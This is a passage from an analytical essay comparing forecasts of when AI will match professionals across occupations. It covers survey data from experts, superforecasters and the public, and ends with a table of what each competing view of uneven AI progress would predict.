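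The more careful 2026 definition requires the AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It can still be worse than people at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so it needn't match every human ability. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. Both groups therefore expect the unevenness to last, with about 20 years between AI that is reliable at a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work.

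The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that its dates may be too late. It expected the longest software tasks that a model could do with 80% success to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos before the survey closed. If experts are too cautious about programming, they may be too cautious about everything else, or the gap between programming and other abilities may turn out wider than they think.

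The public also expects AI to make major discoveries before it can do ordinary jobs. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among the staff of Anthropic, which ran the survey, 91% expected the discovery and over half expected AI to be able to do that much of their work. People know the details of their own jobs better than those of a Nobel laureate's, which may explain some of this difference. The same would apply to researchers who think AI will automate every profession except theirs.

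### What each forecast would lead one to observe

Toner and Aschenbrenner could both be right about the distant future, so only the years in between can distinguish their forecasts. Here is what one would expect to see under each, and under the view that AI stays uneven until it can do its own research:

| | One line | Many lines | Uneven until AI research is automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak abilities | Keep pace with the strong ones | Some barely move for years | Lag, then improve quickly |
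| Abilities nobody works on | Improve anyway | Mostly stay weak | Stay weak until AI works on them |
| Remote jobs | Companies soon replace whole jobs | People keep the parts AI is bad at | As with many lines at first, then whole jobs go |

Taken literally, the single line is already wrong, because an AI at the level of an expert should not make a schoolchild's mistakes, and current models sometimes do. Aschenbrenner's milder version, in which AI has a few known handicaps that developers remove one by one, matches the evidence better. It fits the rapid gains in computer use and on ARC-AGI-3. It fits less well with the results on Epoch AI's work tasks, where Anthropic's newer model improved a great deal and OpenAI's didn't, since general progress should have improved both.

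The middle row would be the most informative but is the hardest to test. Once researchers publish a benchmark for a neglected ability, developers start working on it, and any later improvement fits all three columns. For a fair test, someone would have to try every new model on a secret list of ordinary things that people can do and that no developer has reason to train on.

The last column can't be tested until AI research is largely automated, which Aschenbrenner expects by the end of 2027. If AI is doing most of the research by then and the remaining gaps close within a year or two, he will have been right about the part of his forecast that matters most. If AI research is automated and models still can't manage a university's grants, it will be much harder to argue that the gaps existed only for lack of research effort.
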